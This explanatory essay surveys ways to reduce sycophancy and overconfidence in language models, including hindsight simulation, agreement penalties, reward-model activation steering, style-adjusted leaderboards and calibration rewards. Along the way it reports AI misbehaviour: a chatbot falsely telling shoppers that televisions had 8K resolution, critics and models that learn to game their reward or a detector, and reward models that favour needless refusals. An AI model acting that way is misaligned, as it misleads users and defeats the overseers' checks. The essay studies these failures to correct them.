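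Developers can also give raters a critique written by a language model. Confirming a fault is usually easier than finding one, so a critique that names an input on which a program fails could help raters who would otherwise run only a few simple tests. But the critic may also object to correct answers. If it objects to 20% of them and raters always believe it, they will reject that 20%, which is a smaller share than in most of the estimates from Wen and colleagues' study. However, everyone who read the same critique would make the same mistake, so a majority vote couldn't remove it. If the critic were trained on raters' approval, it could also learn to write persuasive objections instead of true ones. Critiques are therefore safest when they contain something the rater can check.

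### Ratings after the consequences

Someone who rates shopping advice before buying anything has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the adviser can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose *hindsight simulation*, in which raters see a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

In the main test of hindsight simulation, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see a table of the features of three products. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the products or nothing. With ordinary feedback, the customer then rates the chatbot, while with hindsight simulation, the customer learns whether the product has the feature before rating it.

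The researchers scored each decision by its *true utility*. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. As they trained a model on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero. In one example, this model falsely stated that two of the televisions had 8K resolution, while the model trained with hindsight correctly stated that none of them did.

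They then had 200 people use chatbots trained in one of the two ways. Ratings were on a five-point scale.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly the same, and the advantage of the chatbot trained with hindsight appeared only after people learned what they had bought. A developer who collected only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer that chatbot.

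This is good evidence that the timing of a rating can matter, but it comes from an easy case. The study used only ten shopping scenarios with replies generated in advance, and each purchase had one clear requirement. The training feedback came from a language model playing the customer rather than from people.

Simulating the consequences of personal advice would be much harder. If a user asks whether to apologise to their girlfriend, the simulator has to predict how she will react. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors needn't encourage deception, because developers can keep the chatbot's claims out of the simulation. That removes the incentive to mislead the user about the outcome, but the simulator can still make systematic errors. If it wrongly predicts that most apologies make things worse, training will discourage the chatbot from recommending them.

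### A penalty on agreement

Developers can also leave the ratings alone and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest change that stops training from making a model agree more often with false beliefs. As before, g is 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the user. The new reward is

corrected reward = reward − λ × g

The penalty λ depends on the averages m₁ and m₀ defined earlier, which are the average values of e^(β × reward) among agreeing and correcting answers:

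λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or 0 if that is negative

The penalty multiplies the weight that training gives each agreeing answer by m₀/m₁. This makes the average weight of agreeing answers equal to that of corrections, so training doesn't change the share of either. Of all the ways to prevent an increase in agreement, this one keeps the trained model closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

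In the earlier example with a few very persuasive agreeing answers, training at a β of 1 raised agreement from 50% to 85%. In that example, m₁ was 15.7 and m₀ was 2.7, so a penalty of about 1.76 is required to keep agreement at 50%.

But the penalty doesn't change which agreeing answers score highest. The most persuasive ones rose from 10% of agreeing answers before training to 94% afterwards, with or without the penalty. The model agrees with false beliefs no more often than before, but its agreeing answers are much more persuasive.

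Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This penalty keeps agreement from rising on average, but agreement can still rise on some prompts.

Both versions need a reliable way to detect agreement. The detector could be an LLM judge, a small model trained for this or a measurement of the model's internal activity. It has to distinguish a neutral reply from a mild endorsement. The developer also has to know that the user's belief is false, because penalising agreement with a true belief would train the model to contradict people who are right. Under strong optimisation pressure, a model may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by burying a token objection in a long reply that readers will take as agreement.

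Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their penalty in training. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy when the reward was used to select the best of several answers. These experiments support the general approach, but don't show that the smallest penalty preserves more of training's benefits than a cruder one.

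The penalty also can't remove sycophancy that a model already has when preference training begins. Yang and colleagues found such sycophancy on ELEPHANT and two other tests. In all nine combinations of test and model family, the models' sycophancy scores before preference training were at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

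Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each training dataset activated a pattern associated with sycophancy inside the models. In every model family, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example answers, not preference data. This evidence is suggestive, not causal, but it gives developers good reason to clean up the example answers as well as the ratings.

### Removing a bias from the reward model

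A reward model converts a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and calculates the reward from it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) try to remove a bias from these numbers without retraining the model.

To correct a bias against hedges, they take pairs of identical answers, one plain and one beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They average the activations for each kind and subtract one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then replace each activation h with

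h − α × (p · h) × p

Here p has length 1, and p · h measures how far the activation points in the hedging direction. When the strength α is 1, the formula removes that part of the activation completely, and the reward no longer depends on it.

The researchers tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2. Before the correction, the models were on average 22.6% less accurate at choosing a correct answer over a wrong one when the correct answer was hedged. All five also preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong answers. The correction reduced both problems. When a reward model could identify the right answer without hedges, it now generally preferred the plain version, and when it couldn't, it preferred the hedged one, which is close to rewarding warranted hedges and penalising empty ones.

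But removing too much can destroy useful information. In another test, the researchers added low, medium or high confidence labels to answers and measured whether a reward model preferred higher confidence on questions it got right. In this table, 1 means a perfect correlation and 0 means no correlation.

| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
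| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

At full strength, the correction doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but more than halved it for the two Llama-based models, which were better calibrated at the start. A developer would therefore have to tune the strength for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

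The corrections had little effect on average accuracy on RewardBench 2. It stayed at 70.1% after the hedging correction and fell to 69.3% after the length correction. Combining the corrections for length, hedging and answer position also gave 69.3%.

The method did not work for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models chose it 24 to 63% of the time, even though they had chosen the right answer when the user suggested nothing. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without making the models worse in other ways, such as agreeing less with users who were right. This is probably because whether agreement is good depends on the facts. Hedging and length can be recognised from the text alone, but the wording of an agreeing reply doesn't show whether the user was right.

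### Adjusting votes for length and tone

LMArena corrects its leaderboard with statistics instead of changing a reward model. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add differences in style to the usual formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γz))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, z is a difference in style and γ is its estimated effect on votes. For length, z is based on the difference in length divided by the combined length. Replies of 500 and 520 word fragments have a ratio of 0.02, so they count as nearly equal, while replies of 20 and 40 have a ratio of 0.33. The full version also includes headings, bold text and lists.

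Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, also adjusted for emojis and tone. In the unadjusted votes, very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Adjusting for tone lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7. Very negative replies unexpectedly beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. In those cases the tone was part of the request, so it would be a mistake to treat it as mere style.

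The same objection applies to length. A long answer may win because it explains its reasoning well, and the regression would then attribute the effect of the explanation to length. Both teams acknowledge this kind of problem. They compare replies that differ in many ways at once, so they can't separate the effect of length or tone from the effect of the quality that often comes with it. Li and colleagues suggest randomised trials as a next step.

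Fein and colleagues found that corrections for length can go too far. They tested how well reward models scored correct solutions to school maths problems above wrong ones, which averaged 184 words. The correct solutions were about 171 words long in one version and padded to about 477 in the other. The older DeBERTa model did better with the padded solutions, showing the usual bias towards length. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove that bias, did worse with the padded solutions, rejecting some correct answers because they were long.

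Adjusting ratings for style can help a correction that raters mark down only because it is short or sounds neutral. But the adjustment is the same for a long explanation of the truth and an equally long defence of a falsehood, so it can't remove a preference for the falsehood itself.

### Rewarding honest confidence

On questions with an answer key, developers can replace ratings with a reward for being right. If the reward is simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence with each answer and use

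reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of forecast accuracy.

If a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right, it can expect these rewards:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
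| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Honest confidence gives the highest average. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when q equals p, so honesty is always best. The remaining term, p², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also has a reason to give its best answer.

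Rewarding calibration alone would not work, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Some other scoring rules have the same flaw even with the reward for correctness added. With a logarithmic score, an answer with a 20% chance of being right would earn about −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong one would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions, each with paragraphs to consult. They removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer, so the model often had reason to be unsure. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 37 points. The new reward gave 62.1% accuracy and a calibration error of 3 points. Asking the model trained on correctness to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error only to 34 points, so most of the improvement came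 from the reward.

On six other sets of questions, calibration error averaged 21 points with the new reward and 46 points without it. The model was still badly overconfident, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true. A variant for mathematics, which began with a short stage of training on example answers, had better calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without that extra stage. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward by also using the confidence a model expresses about its reasoning.

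The reward removes raters' penalty on warranted doubt because it involves no raters. Users may still dislike the result, although the studies of human advice suggest that people accept a numerical probability more readily than "I'm not sure".

### Making "I don't know" better than a poor guess

Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a model never loses on average by answering, as long as it states its confidence honestly. Sometimes it would be better for the model not to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. If a model should answer only when it is more than t likely to be right, the penalty is

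L = t / (1 − t)

If a wrong answer loses L points, a model with a chance p of being right earns p − (1 − p) × L on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than the threshold t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper gives 2 in error). A model that is 60% sure would then lose 0.6 points on average by guessing, so it should say that it doesn't know. If it were 90% sure, it should answer, because it would earn 0.6 points on average.

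Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess freely in a quiz but hold back when a mistake would be serious. They propose this for tests rather than as a training reward, but they argue that tests that reward guessing still shape models, because developers choose data and methods partly by test scores.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, measured the downside of ordinary scoring on 4,326 factual questions. They compared four models' normal answers with their answers under a simple safeguard, in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. The table shows points per 100 questions when the questions mentioned no scoring rule.

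| Model | No penalty, normal | No penalty, safeguard | 1-point penalty, normal | 1-point penalty, safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

Every model lost some correct answers with the safeguard, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a penalty of 1 point, the safeguard improved every model's score.

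When the researchers stated the rule in the question, models abstained more as the penalties rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

This scoring does not account for hedged answers such as "I would guess Nouakchott", which can be more useful than either a bare guess or no answer. Real users also rarely say how sure they want a model to be. In many tests the grader is itself a language model, which may mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

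### Proofs and tests

In mathematics, a computer can replace the rater. If a model writes its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, nobody has to judge whether the argument is convincing. A human rater might doubt a correct proof because it is long or its approach looks strange, but Lean accepts a step if it follows from the definitions and earlier steps.

A proof checker allows different mistakes. It confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. It can also reject a correct argument because the formal version leaves out a step. If developers rewarded a model only when the checker accepted its proof, they would penalise sound reasoning that the model couldn't yet formalise.

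Software tests are a weaker check because they cover only some inputs. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, and after training, people found it harder to catch the model's faulty programs. Shapira and colleagues call a bias in this kind of reward a failure of specification. The developer has rewarded the wrong thing, even though no rater has misjudged anything.

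Most of what people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way. No program can confirm that a user should apologise, that a joke is good or that a refusal was kind enough. Training on questions that can be checked may partly help with the rest. Damani and colleagues' model became better calibrated on subjects it hadn't trained on, though it was still overconfident. Liang and colleagues trained only on shopping conversations and found that scores on a test of factual accuracy rose modestly, from 0.44 to 0.50, while sycophancy barely changed.

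For everything else, developers often use LLM judges. But some judges reject correct answers because they contain hedges, and others choose flattering replies more often than people do. A judge can also make the same mistake on millions of answers. Developers need to test a judge against an answer key before using it, as they would test human raters.

### When a correction goes too far

A model that ignored everything users said would never be sycophantic, but it would be useless. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* shows how a test of sycophancy alone can mislead. The researchers gave a model suggested answers that contradicted its own. On half of the questions, the model had been wrong and the suggestion was right.

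Claude Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, but some of its resistance to users seems to be resistance to any new information. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

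The models may differ in how strongly they hold their first answers, so the researchers also changed the instructions given to a single model. Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less willing to accept reliable sources, which the instructions didn't mention. The two effects had a correlation of 0.87 in the four recent commercial models and 0.90 in two older open models, where the researchers also adjusted internal activity. Disabling a small set of the open models' weights that supported sycophancy also made those models less receptive to corrections from reliable sources.

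Changing the prompt can restore variety in creative writing, but *SWAY* (2026) found that telling a model not to be sycophantic can make it more sycophantic.

Training can do better, at least on some models. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested whether several methods made models reject true corrections. In 1,000 cases where a model had answered wrongly, the user tentatively suggested the right answer. Three models trained with the paper's own method, which teaches them to reason about their uncertainty, accepted 64.8%, 72.1% and 79.6% of these suggestions. Prompting the second model to reason step by step led it to accept more of them, 75.2%, but did little to stop it from accepting false suggestions.

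A better test of a correction is whether it widens the gap between how often a model endorses correct suggestions and how often it endorses wrong ones. Fein and colleagues' figures for reward models show why both rates matter. AllenAI-Llama-8B endorsed 99.6% of users' correct suggestions, the most of any model they tested, but also 58% of wrong ones, a gap of 41 points. Skywork-Qwen-8B endorsed slightly fewer correct suggestions, 96%, but only 24% of wrong ones, a gap of 72 points. The older DeBERTa model endorsed 60% of correct suggestions and 63% of wrong ones, so it failed to distinguish between them.

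Developers can test other corrections in the same way. Reversing votes against appropriate refusals made a reward model safer in Movva and colleagues' experiment, but a test would also need harmless requests to show whether the model had begun to favour needless refusals. A test of a correction for hedging needs both questions that the model reliably answers correctly and questions on which it is guessing. If the model hedges more on both, the correction hasn't helped users see which answers to check.
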